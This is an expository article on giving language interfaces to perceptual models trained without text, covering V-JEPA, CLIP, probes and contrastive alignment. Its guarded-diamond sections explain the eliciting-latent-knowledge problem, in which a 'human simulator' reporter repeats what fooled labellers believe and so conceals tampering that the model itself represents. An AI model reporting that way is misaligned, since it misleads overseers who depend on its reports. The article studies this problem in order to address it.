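# Language interfaces for models trained without text: getting a perceptual model to report what it knows

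## Predictors trained without text, and two kinds of answer an interface can give

Some machine-learning models are trained without text. They learn from video, photographs, DNA sequences or sensor readings, and they output numbers. A language interface is a component added to such a model to turn its internal state into words, scores for words, or answers to questions. The interface has to learn this from example descriptions of the same inputs, usually given by people. This creates the main difficulty of the subject, because the interface may put into words what the model's state represents, or it may give the answer a person would give on seeing the same input. When those two answers agree, nobody can tell from the answer alone which kind it is.

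*Predictor* will mean the whole model whose knowledge people are after.

### A model that fills in hidden video

V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, is a fairly clean example of a predictor. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained it on 22 million clips and still images, with more than a million hours of footage. Its only task was to predict the hidden part of a clip from the visible part, without captions or questions. Researchers call this *self-supervised* training because the correct answers come from the data itself.

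A program first cuts the clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, two frames deep, and removes most of them. The scheme comes from the first V-JEPA, whose training removed about 90 percent of each clip on average (Bardes, Garrido and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*). A network called the *encoder* takes in the remaining blocks and returns a list of numbers for each one, its *embedding*. A second network receives these embeddings and the positions of the missing blocks, and guesses the missing blocks' embeddings rather than their pixels. Assran and colleagues wanted the model to keep what is predictable in a scene, such as the path of a moving object, and to ignore what isn't, such as the exact place of every blade of grass.

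In symbols, training minimises

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

where x is the visible part of the clip, y the hidden part, E the encoder, P the second network and Δ the positions of the missing blocks. The bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. Ē is a slowly moving average of the encoder's own past versions, and sg ("stop-gradient") means that training does not adjust that side of the subtraction. Without these two devices there would be a cheap way to a perfect score: the encoder could return the same constant for every clip, and every guess would then be right. (Assran and colleagues use the word "predictor" for P alone. Here it covers E and P together.) In the latest version of the model Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, apply the loss to the visible blocks as well, and the training remains self-supervised.

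The numbers inside the predictor after it has processed an input are its *latent state*. They are unlabeled, and there are many of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, Tjitrahardja (2026) fed 64 frames from an eight-second clip to one of the smaller V-JEPA 2 encoders, which returned 8,192 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each, or over eight million numbers.

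There are two standard tools for working with such numbers. One is *cosine similarity*, which compares two embeddings a and b by the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths.

The other is the *linear probe*. Someone picks a property, collects clips with and without it, and trains a weighted sum of the latent state, w·z + b, to come out positive when the property is present. Only w and b change during training, and the predictor is called *frozen* because its own weights stay fixed. A weighted sum can compute very little by itself, so if the probe succeeds, the property was probably laid out in the latent state already. Tjitrahardja's probe classified whether an object in the clip underwent a physical change. It reached a balanced accuracy of 65 percent on a single split of the data,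 a modest result given that guessing gives 50. Assran and colleagues used a four-layer probe and identified hand movements on a standard test with 77 percent accuracy. But a four-layer probe can learn a good deal by itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the property was already laid out in the latent state.

### Why words, and four ways of getting them

A model like this can respond to things its users would want to hear about. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from infant research. They showed V-JEPA pairs of videos that were alike except that one contained something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. At each moment they measured the distance between the embeddings the model predicted and the embeddings of what then happened,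 and called this distance surprise. The impossible video gave the higher surprise in 98 percent of pairs on one benchmark, and in 66 and 62 percent on two others, where chance is 50 percent. These figures are favourable because the researchers used the length of preceding video that worked best for each property. But untrained copies of the network did clearly worse on all three benchmarks.

But surprise is only one number per moment. It rises when the ball fails to reappear, and it would also rise if the ball came out as a cube. To find out which happened, a person has to watch the clip, and that only helps if they can see what the model detected. A probe does better, but it answers only the question that its labels were collected for. A language interface would let people ask questions that nobody had prepared in advance. It might also let them audit the basis for a model's predictions.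 Tjitrahardja looked inside V-JEPA 2 to learn whether a correct prediction about an object depends on the hands touching it or only on the surrounding scene.

People have built four main kinds of interface:

- *Contrastive alignment* trains a text encoder until the embedding of a description has a high cosine similarity to the predictor's embedding of the matching input and a low one to the rest.
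- *Mapping into an existing image-text space* trains a function from the predictor's features to the embeddings of another model, one that already places pictures and sentences together, so that its text encoder can serve for both.
- A *concept bottleneck* makes a prediction pass through scores for named concepts, such as "striped" or "has wings", and computes the result from those scores.
- An *adapter* is a small trained layer that converts the latent state into vectors which a language model takes in as if they were text.

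Assran and colleagues joined V-JEPA 2 to a language model in the last of these ways, using 88.5 million images and videos paired with text. Every kind of interface needs descriptions from a *describer*, which can be a person, or a database or model standing in for one. Information the describer leaves out may be missing from the answers. In *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026), a linear probe detected differences in playback speed from V-JEPA's frozen features with 87 percent accuracy, while a language model that had learned from captions and questions about the same kind of features answered at chance.

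### The guarded diamond

Besides leaving something out, as that interface did, an interface might give a confident answer that contradicts the predictor's state. The standard illustration comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation. In this thought experiment, a vault contains a diamond, a camera, and a large array of locks, traps and other machinery too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates it for them. The system is built around a predictor that takes the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video they would approve of.

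Some sequences of actions can fool the camera. A thief may replace the diamond with a convincing fake, or someone may fix a picture in front of the lens. The predicted video then shows a diamond on its pedestal, and the people approve. But the prediction is correct, and it's hard to see how the predictor could have made it without representing the trick somewhere in its latent state, because the trick is why the camera still shows a diamond.

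The owners attach an interface, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Training requires correct answers, which the owners can get only for scenes that people fully understand. They collect many such scenes, including clumsy attempts at tampering that anyone would notice, and train the interface until its answers match the correct ones. They hope it will also answer correctly about scenes that nobody can judge.

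Two different interfaces would pass this training. The first is the *direct translator*, which answers according to what the predictor's latent state represents. Christiano and colleagues describe how this would work for a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a web of variables joined by probabilities. Suppose the predictor has one variable for each point in space, recording what is there. A person has a cruder variable, "where the diamond is", with values like "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The direct translator searches the points for the diamond, finds which of the person's values matches its location, and answers from that value.

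The second is the *human simulator*. It takes from the predictor only what a person would see (the video and the list of actions), works out what that person would conclude, and gives that as its answer. The report says that the translator fills in what the human *should* believe, and the simulator what the human *would* believe. If the thief leaves a good fake, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes.

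On training scenes that people have labelled correctly, the translator and the simulator give the same answers, so training on those scenes cannot tell them apart. Labelling mistakes favour the simulator. If people mislabel 50 scenes out of 10,000, the simulator makes the same 50 mistakes and scores perfectly, while the translator answers those 50 correctly and is marked wrong on all of them. Training scores answers only against the labels, and a later post, *ELK Proposal*, observes that the simulator "exactly reproduces the labeling process".

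Christiano and colleagues accept that training might produce the translator, since the predictor has already worked out the scene and reading off the result may be the most natural way to answer. They don't claim to know which of the two interfaces gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights during training) would find. They judge training methods by the worst case, so a method fails if someone can describe one coherent situation in which it produces the wrong interface. They defend using a Bayes net on similar grounds, since a method that fails on a simple predictor is unlikely to work on a messier one. Their argument therefore shows that good answers to checkable questions don't settle which interface training has produced. They don't estimate how often real interfaces turn out to be of each kind, which would take experiments to find out. There are also proposals for making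 training more likely to produce the translator, but these have counterexamples too.

Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a clear failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model knows that it is wrong. They suggest that the last condition is most likely to hold when the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event, but the answer given is that the event did not happen. This test is useful because people can check predictions without deciding whether a network has beliefs.

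In a model like V-JEPA, as in the vault, an interface connected only to the latent state can still be a human simulator. A latent state rich enough to represent a hidden swap will normally also contain what the scene looks like, and the interface can work out from that what an onlooker would say. A direct translator can also be wrong about the world, because it is faithful only to the predictor. In experiments by Garrido and colleagues, V-JEPA's surprise at impossible collisions was not reliably better than an untrained network's. If its latent state contains nothing useful about collisions, a direct translator should do badly on questions about them, and an interface that answers them well must be getting its answers from somewhere else.

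### How much language the predictor has already had

Many well-known vision models are exposed to language during training, before any interface is added, although the discussion so far assumes that language enters with the interface. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) sort image encoders by how much human language their training included, and compare how well a language model can use the features of one encoder of each kind. BEiT was trained without language, by filling in masked parts of images. NF-ResNet was trained with class labels. It learned to assign each image to one of the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection whose categories come from a dictionary-like database of English. Its training included no sentences, but it did learn to divide the visual world into categories that match English nouns. CLIP was trained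 on images with full captions.

CLIP is the most important case because people often treat its image encoder as a plain vision model. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes its training on 400 million pictures with accompanying text. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raised the cosine similarity between each picture and its own text and lowered it for all mismatched pairs. Because the image encoder was trained this way, it is not a text-free predictor, even when used alone on pictures.

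Training with captions measurably changes an encoder's features. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two encoders of the same design on the same 10 million images, one with captions, as in CLIP, and the other with DINO, a self-supervised method that uses only the images. Linear probes for general object categories did about equally well on both (65.8 and 66.4 percent on ImageNet), but for car models the caption-trained encoder led by 74.7 to 54.1 percent. The caption-trained encoder also tended to group pictures that showed the same kind of object or contained the same words, while the DINO encoder tended to group pictures with similar colours and style. So if an interface can easily name things from CLIP's features, part of the explanation may be that captions had already arranged those features by name.

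"None" also needs qualifying. Web images often contain signs, labels and diagrams, and an encoder can learn from the lettering without captions. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder only on the 1.3 percent of their images that showed charts, tables or documents. Joined to a language model, it scored 40.4 on questions about text and charts, against 26.8 for the same design trained on all the images and 36.1 for a CLIP model of equal size. The choice of data can also introduce human categories. Assran and colleagues filtered their largest source of video, taken from YouTube, to resemble four existing datasets of human activities. People's ideas of what counts as an activity therefore influenced which videos the model was trained on, even though the training used no labels.

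A predictor trained without text can lose that status later. Assran and colleagues attached V-JEPA 2 to a language model both with the encoder frozen and with its weights trained along with the rest. In matched runs, training the encoder gave a somewhat higher average score, 54.4 against 52.3. They used both setups, noting that freezing gives a cleaner signal about the quality of the visual features. The frozen setup is the one to examine for what the video model learned from video, despite its lower score, because training on captions can change the encoder.

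## Deciding what the report should be about

Freezing the encoder keeps the predictor as it was, but people still have to decide what they want an interface to tell them about it. A sentence attached to an input can be about three different things:

- What is *visible* in the input is what a competent person can tell by looking at it.
- What is *readable* from the latent state is what a probe, or some other reader of the numbers, can recover better than by guessing.
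- What the predictor *uses* is whatever affects its output. A predictor uses a property if its output would change when the part of the latent state carrying that property changes and the rest stays the same.

These can differ for medical images, but for everyday pictures they overlap so much that it's easy to treat them as one.

### A chest X-ray

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, trained networks to detect 14 conditions, including fluid around the lungs. They then froze a network and trained a new final layer, in effect a linear probe, to predict the patient's race or sex from its features. They evaluated the probe by AUC, the chance that a random member of a group gets a higher score than a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.78 to 0.80 for race, depending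 on the group, and more than 0.90 for sex.

Radiologists can see only some of this. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, asked three of them, each with over ten years' experience in chest imaging, to judge sex, age and race from 480 X-rays. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and only marginally better than guessing on race. (The AI model in the same study had trained on radiology reports, so only the human results are relevant here.)

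Whether a model uses the information is harder to establish. Glocker and colleagues plotted the disease detector's features and outputs and found that healthy and diseased patients separated clearly, with no obvious pattern by race or sex. A second network, trained to predict race, sex and disease together, detected disease about as well as the original. That could also happen if the original already used race, but then a probe for race should have worked about as well on both networks, and its AUC was about 0.17 lower on the original.

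| Property | Visible to radiologists | Readable from the latent state | Used to detect fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of fluid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Mostly | Yes | No sign of it |
| Race | Hardly | Yes | No strong evidence |

A report of what is visible would therefore mention fluid and sex. A report of everything readable would add race. A report of what the detector uses would, as far as anyone can tell, mention only fluid, though this is the least certain of the three. Statistical tests found no significant difference between the detector's outputs for men and women, but found some differences by race, including in Black patients' scores for fluid, and Glocker and colleagues don't rule out a weak connection.

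Other researchers draw a stronger conclusion from the same kind of probe. As Glocker and colleagues recount, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* found that race could be read from a disease detector's features and concluded that such models risk relying on it. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* links the encoding of race, sex and age to gaps in how well models serve different groups. Glocker and colleagues reply that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses the information. Their best evidence is that a probe read race almost equally well (0.77 to 0.79) from the features of a network trained only on everyday photographs. Even a network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. Much of what the probe found was therefore already in the X-rays and remained in the networks' features.

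A probe can read a property perfectly even when that property has no effect on the model's output. Suppose a detector computes its output as z₁ + z₂, while a probe for sex computes z₁ − z₂. If z₁ goes up by 1 and z₂ goes down by 1, the probe's answer changes by 2 and the detector's output stays the same. A failed probe is also inconclusive because, as the survey *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) points out, the information may be there in a form that the probe cannot learn to read.

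A feature that is plainly visible in a picture can also be hard to read from the latent state. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on pictures of shapes in various colours and textures. In one experiment, shape and colour each predicted the correct label perfectly, so a network could rely on either. A linear probe could read colour almost perfectly from one of the trained networks, but it read shape much less well, and at some layers less well than from an untrained copy. Anyone describing such a picture would write "a red triangle", which is correct about the picture but a poor guide to what the network represents, because it had mostly kept the colour.

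### Describing, justifying and explaining

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) wanted image classifiers to explain their outputs in words. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, they separated *introspection*, which explains how a model arrived at its output ("This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation"), from *justification*, which explains how the visible evidence fits the output ("because it has red eyes"). They chose to produce justifications, which may be more useful to people who don't know how vision systems work.

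They also distinguish justification from description. "A large bird with a white neck and black back in the water" describes a picture of a western grebe, but it also fits a Laysan albatross. A justification has to be true of the picture and also identify the species, so it should mention the grebe's red eye.

Hendricks and colleagues' sentence generator received a bird classifier's features and its predicted species. Training rewarded it for matching sentences that people had written about the same picture, and for producing sentences from which another network could predict the species. Neither reward depended on which features had influenced the classifier. Hendricks and colleagues stress that the human sentences described birds and were not collected to explain a decision. They also say that supplying the species can correct the generator when it confuses a red eye with a red eyebrow.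 This probably makes the sentence more accurate, but it also means that the generator may produce "red eye" because red eyes are typical of grebes, whether or not the classifier responded to the eye in this picture.

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, collected real justifications by giving annotators a picture with the correct activity and asking them to complete the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because..". Human judges rated 38.2 percent of the system's explanations of activities at least as good as human ones when it had trained on justifications, compared with 22.9 percent when it had trained on descriptions. For questions about images, the figures were 45.1 and 34.5 percent. So it matters which kind of text people collect. But the annotators were explaining how a person can recognize the activity, without knowing how the model recognized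 it.

Park and colleagues' measurements suggest how much a system's justification can differ from the basis for its answer. One part of their system chose the answer and another wrote the justification, and each had an attention map, a set of weights over regions of the picture. For activities, the rank correlation with the regions that people marked as evidence was 0.39 for the justifying part's map and 0.01 for the answering part's. Attention is only a rough guide to what a network uses, but the justification evidently drew on different parts of the picture from the decision. An earlier version of the work, *Attentive Explanations* (2016), had classed the text as justification and the display of attention as introspection.

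Justifications can still be useful. Park and colleagues asked people to guess whether the system had answered correctly, without showing them its answer. On activities, they were right 51.5 percent of the time with no explanation and 80.5 percent with one. This is probably partly because the justifying part receives the system's answer as an input, so people can infer from a text about vacuuming that the system answered "vacuuming", but not why it did.

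*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) presents a more recent method for describing what a classifier used to make its prediction, rather than what is visible in the picture. The method finds the neurons that contributed most to the prediction, generates an image that activates them strongly, and translates the classifier's features for that image into words. In one example, where the classifier had predicted "cat", it returned "whisker spots", while a method that translates the features of the whole picture returned "cushions". This is progress, but the method can only choose from phrases written by other models. For each picture, a language model writes 100 phrases typical of the predicted class, and a vision-language model that receives the picture writes 30 more. If the classifier relied on something that neither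 model mentioned, the method would have no phrase for it.

### What training on descriptions produces

If training goes as well as possible, an interface trained on descriptions learns how often each text occurs with each latent state in the data. To derive this, let x be an input, z = f(x) the latent state the predictor computes from it, and t the text a describer writes on seeing x. The interface receives z and assigns a probability q(t|z) to every possible text. Training minimises the average of −log q(t|z) over the texts that describers wrote. This average is lowest only when q(t|z) equals p(t|z), the frequency of text t given z in the data.

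What the best interface learns is therefore p(t|z), and this can be split up by asking which input was behind the state:

p(t|z) = Σₓ p(x|z) p(t|x, z) = Σₓ p(x|z) p(t|x)

The first equality averages over all inputs x that might have produced z. The second drops z from the last factor because the describer saw only the input, so once x is fixed, z gives no further information about what the describer will write.

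The factor p(x|z) is the probability that x was the input, given the state z. It is zero for any input that would have led to a different state, and for the rest it is proportional to how common the input is in the training data. p(t|x) is the probability that a describer who sees x writes t. It depends on the describer's vocabulary, habits and mistakes, but not on the predictor.

The predictor affects only p(x|z), so it determines which inputs the interface can distinguish. If every input gets its own state, p(x|z) is 1 for the actual input, and the formula reduces to p(t|x), the probability that the describer would write t. Any other predictor that keeps the inputs distinct would give the same result. If the predictor instead gives the same state to a clip of a red ball and an equally common clip of a blue one, the best interface will assign "red" and "blue" a probability of one half each.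 In both cases, the predictor only passes information about the input to the interface, with or without loss.

The general form of this result is the data-processing inequality from information theory, under which processing a signal can remove information but never add any. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applies the inequality to language models and concludes that, under a mild assumption, a model's representation of a sentence contains as much information about properties such as parts of speech as the sentence itself.

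The derivation describes an ideal interface with unlimited data and capacity. Real interfaces have limited amounts of both, so the form of the information matters to them as well as the amount. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) notes that a language model's representations are in practice much more useful than the raw sentence, although they contain no more information. A good predictor can therefore make an interface much better. There is some hope of getting a direct translator, because reading off the predictor's conclusions may be easier than working out what a describer would think. But the descriptions don't require one, and an interface may score well on them only because it receives the input in a convenient form. With language models, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports strong scores on a common test of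 this kind without access to the internals of the model being described.

Justifications change the formula only slightly. Park and colleagues' annotators saw the picture and a label y, so p(t|x) becomes p(t|x, y), and at run time the system's own answer replaces y. The text now depends on the predictor's answer as well as the input, but still not on how the predictor reached that answer. To describe what the predictor uses, the person writing the text would need some evidence from inside it, such as how the output changes when someone alters part of the latent state.

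### Ten mislabelled clips in a thousand

The vault with the diamond illustrates this with one question, "Is the diamond still there?" Suppose there are 1,000 training clips. In 990 of them, people can see what happened and label it correctly. In the other 10, a thief has left a fake so good that the labellers answer yes. Suppose also that the predictor's latent state represents the truth in every clip.

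The human simulator copies the 10 wrong labels and makes 0 training errors, while the direct translator makes 10. If each interface gives 99 percent probability to its own answer, the average loss, −log q, is about 0.010 for the simulator and 0.056 for the translator. Training lowers this loss, so it favours the simulator. The derivation gives the same result. On a tampered clip p(yes|x) is 1, so if the latent state distinguishes tampered clips from the rest, the interface with the lowest average loss answers yes on them.

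Now give both interfaces 100 new clips, of which 5 contain an equally good fake.

| | Errors on the 1,000 training labels | Errors on 100 new clips, against the truth | Errors on 100 new clips, against labels from deceived people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Direct translator | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The simulator is right about 95 percent of the new clips, but it misses every theft that fooled people. The usual check, a test on clips held back from training, would not reveal this if the same people had labelled those clips. It would give the simulator a perfect score and rank the translator below it.

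The two interfaces give the same answer whenever a person's conclusion from the clip matches what the latent state represents, as it does for 990 of the training clips and 95 of the new ones. They also agree when a trick fools both the predictor and the people, in which case both interfaces wrongly answer yes.

### Changes that would separate them

Leaving out the 10 bad clips removes the penalty on the translator, but it doesn't distinguish between the two interfaces, since both make 0 errors on the remaining 990. Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to remove this penalty, such as finding the few examples with an outsized influence on the interface and relabelling or discarding them. They also suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong. In the vault this would not be enough by itself, because deceived people are confident, so the researchers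 propose training an AI critic to point out how a judgement might be mistaken.

Correcting the 10 labels separates the two interfaces, because the simulator then makes 10 errors and the translator makes none. The correct labels have to come from someone who knows more than the clip shows, or from clips staged so that the answer is known in advance. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool the onlookers, and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an onlooker happens to check numbers 7, 12 and 90 and notices nothing. An interface that imitates this onlooker will get the clip wrong.

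Their objection is that training could produce a better simulator instead of a translator. An interface that imitates an onlooker who checks all hundred weaknesses would answer correctly on every clip a human operator could stage. It would fail only on a trick that depends on something no human knows, and the training data contains no such clips. Correct labels therefore rule out an interface that copies ordinary onlookers, but they don't rule out other simulators.

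They also reward something slightly different from translation. The formula for p(t|z) holds wherever the labels come from, because z is computed from x. With true labels, p(t|x) is the probability that t is true given the input, so the best interface gives the best estimate of the truth that can be extracted from the latent state. Suppose the predictor misjudged 2 of the 10 tampered clips, but its latent state still contained traces of the fake. The direct translator would repeat both mistakes, while an interface that used the traces to work out the truth would make none, so training would favor it. That may be the better interface for someone guarding a diamond, but on exactly the clips where the predictor is wrong, it misleads someone who wants to know what the predictor has concluded.

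The data would favour the translator over an interface of this kind only if it included clips that the predictor gets wrong, labelled with the predictor's conclusion instead of the truth. Sometimes we can infer that conclusion from its predictions. If a video model predicts that a ball will roll out from behind a screen, "the ball is still behind the screen" is a reasonable label for its state, even if someone has taken the ball away. For many other questions, the predictions don't determine the label, and a latent state may not always have one correct translation.

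## Training a text encoder to agree with the predictor

In contrastive alignment, people supply the sentences and the interface computes how well each one matches the latent state, so it doesn't have to generate text. This approach became popular through CLIP, which trained its image and text encoders together on captions, but the method also works with an image encoder that is already trained.

### How CLIP learns from pairs

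Radford and colleagues trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each training step takes a batch of N pictures with their captions. The image encoder turns picture i into an embedding uᵢ, and the text encoder turns caption j into an embedding vⱼ of the same length. A program then computes the cosine similarity of every picture with every caption. For a batch of three, with invented numbers, the result might look like this:

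| | "fresh bananas" | "my new scooter" | "dog on a beach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of bananas | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Photo of a scooter | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Photo of a dog | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The matching pairs lie on the diagonal. Training treats each row as a multiple-choice question about which caption belongs to the picture. It divides the similarities by a *temperature* τ, a small positive number that the model also learns, and converts them into probabilities. If τ is 0.05, the top row becomes 6, 3 and 2, and the correct caption gets a probability of e⁶ / (e⁶ + e³ + e²), or about 0.94. Training likewise treats each column as a question about which picture belongs to the caption. For "fresh bananas", the correct picture gets a probability of about 0.96.

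With sᵢⱼ = cos(uᵢ, vⱼ) / τ, the loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The first logarithm comes from the rows and the second from the columns. *SLIP* (2025) describes the loss as the average of two cross-entropies, one for each direction. A model that spread its probability evenly over CLIP's 32,768 candidates would have a loss of about 10.4.

The trained model can then classify pictures into categories that nobody had chosen in advance. A user writes one sentence per category, such as "a photo of a banana", and the text encoder embeds each sentence. As Tonoy, Ghiasvand and colleagues (2026) write it in *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases*, the probability of category k for a picture with embedding u is

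p(k|x) = exp(cos(u, vₖ) / τ) / Σᵢ exp(cos(u, vᵢ) / τ)

Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification because the model gets no labelled examples of the categories. The probabilities of the sentences on the list always add up to 1, so if the list contains only "a cat" and "a car", one of them will get a probability of at least one half, even for a photo of bananas.

### Freezing the image side

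The simplest way to turn this into an interface for a finished predictor is to freeze the image encoder and train only the text encoder, as Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2021) did in *LiT* ("locked-image tuning"). In the plainest version, a sentence's score is the cosine similarity between its embedding and the latent state. Apart from the division by the vectors' lengths, this is a linear probe whose weights come from the text encoder. The text encoder can therefore produce a new probe for any sentence a user types, although it is trained on captions instead of labels for the property in question.

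Freezing the image encoder also improved the results. After training on up to 4 billion image-text pairs, Zhai and colleagues' frozen version classified 70.1 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 57.2 percent when the same pretrained encoder was trained further and 50.6 percent when both encoders started from scratch. The frozen version had a higher loss on the pairs it was trained on, but a lower loss on captions from other sources. Training the image encoder on web captions apparently made it fit those captions better but other data worse.

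The encoder behind LiT's best results was trained on labelled photographs, but Zhai and colleagues also tried two trained on images alone, MoCo-v3 and DINO. In a smaller experiment, these reached 55.4 and 55.5 percent on ImageNet, about the same as an encoder trained on a large set of labels (55.9). An encoder trained on ImageNet's own categories reached 64.3 percent, partly because it had already learned the categories in the test. It was worse than DINO at finding the right caption for a picture, at 25.4 percent against 33.4.

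*DINOv2 Meets Text* (Jose, Moutakanni et al., 2024) applied the method to several self-supervised encoders. ImageNet accuracy was 52.3 percent with MAE (which learns by filling in missing pixels), 67.7 percent with I-JEPA (the still-image relative of V-JEPA) and 78.8 percent with DINOv2. The encoders also differ in size and training data, so the results don't isolate the effect of training method. As with a linear probe, low accuracy doesn't prove that the encoder represents less.

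The full system, dino.txt, adds two trainable layers on top of the frozen DINOv2. It also represents a picture by its overall embedding joined to the average of its patch embeddings, so that the text encoder learns to match local detail as well. The extra layers left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged (79.8 and 79.7 percent), but with them the system found the right picture for 42.1 percent of captions, up from 35.1 percent. Because these layers were trained on captions, they belong to the interface. The text embedding therefore matches a modified version of the latent state, and a good score may depend partly on the modification.

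*DINOv3* (2025) uses the same method with a newer encoder. The table below compares it with two models whose image encoders learned from captions, CLIP and the more recent SigLIP 2. The last column covers the task of labelling every region of a scene. It gives the overlap between predicted and correct regions, where 100 is perfect.

| | ImageNet accuracy | Right picture found for a caption | Region labelling (ADE20k) |
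|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.6 | 37.1 | 6.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 83.1 | 55.3 | 10.8 |
| DINOv2 with text | 81.6 | 45.0 | 19.2 |
| DINOv3 with text | 82.3 | 45.6 | 24.7 |

The encoders trained without captions are about as good as SigLIP 2 at naming the main object and much better at locating things, but clearly worse at matching whole captions. Jose and colleagues attribute this weakness to freezing the vision encoder, since they found that dino.txt's text encoder was also worse than CLIP's on text-only tasks.

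Even the best figure for regions is far below what the features allow. A classifier trained on labelled regions, using features from the DINOv3 encoder of the same size, scored 54.9, while the text interface scored 24.7. Vocabulary explains some of that difference. Jose and colleagues noticed that captions rarely use the test's category name "person", because their writers prefer "people", and that the test's "building" almost always means a facade. Choosing names closer to the embeddings raised the score by up to 2.1 points. When they supplied perfect outlines, dino.txt still reached only 38.9, and its mistakes included labelling a bathroom wall "shower".

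Later systems vary in how much they train around the frozen encoder. *TDDN* (2026) freezes both DINOv3 and an existing text encoder, RoBERTa, and trains only connecting modules of about 80 million parameters, in roughly 15 hours. Its full version also uses features from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that learned from captions, so that version is not a clean case of a model trained without text. *dinov3.seg* (2026) trains more, adding modules after the comparison with text to get sharper regions.

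*VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) used the contrastive loss to align a frozen V-JEPA 2 video encoder with text. Between the two was a trainable network taken from the language model Llama 3.2. This network has 490 million parameters, more than the encoder's 304 million. On Something-Something v2, a test of hand movements, the system was right 19.3 percent of the time after training on captions, compared with 9.3 percent for the best other caption-trained model. Accuracy rose to 73.2 percent after further training that included labelled examples from the same kind of test. A four-layer probe on a larger V-JEPA 2 had reached 77 percent, so the information was probably already in the encoder, and training on captions had not connected most of it to the right words. But the added network, like the probe, may have learned part of this by itself.

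### What the score measures

A probe trained on labels estimates whether a property is present, but a contrastive score estimates something else. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) derived what it is. Suppose a picture has latent state z and the batch offers N captions. One was written for this picture, so it comes from p(t|z), the distribution of texts given that state. The others were written for other pictures, so they come from p(t), the distribution of texts in general. By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption i is the right one is

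[p(tᵢ|z) / p(tᵢ)] / Σⱼ [p(tⱼ|z) / p(tⱼ)]

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these. Since the model computes its own as exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), the exponential of the score has to be proportional to the ratio:

s(z, t) = log [ p(t|z) / p(t) ] + constant

If training used only the rows, the constant could differ from picture to picture, as *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes for one-directional losses. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) states the result for the loss in both directions, where the constant is the same for all pairs.

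The ideal interface of the previous section learned p(t|z), the probability that a describer writes t given z. The contrastive score divides this by how often describers write t about any picture. A caption that suits every picture gets a low score even when it is true, and a rare phrase gets a high score if people use it mostly for pictures like this one. The score measures how much a describer's use of t indicates about the picture, and the predictor affects it only through z.

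Take 1,000 photos of bananas, 950 yellow and 50 green, and a predictor whose latent state distinguishes the two colours perfectly. People rarely bother to call a banana yellow. Say they mention the colour in 2 percent of captions for yellow bananas and 50 percent for green ones, and never get it wrong. Then 19 captions contain "yellow" and 25 contain "green". Leaving out the constant, the ideal scores are:

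- "yellow" on a yellow banana: log(0.02 / 0.019) ≈ 0.05
- "green" on a green banana: log(0.50 / 0.025) ≈ 3.0

A colour-blind predictor would score 0 in both cases, because its latent state would not change the probability of either word. So the score for "green" is good evidence that the predictor registers the colour, but the score for "yellow" would be close to 0 either way.

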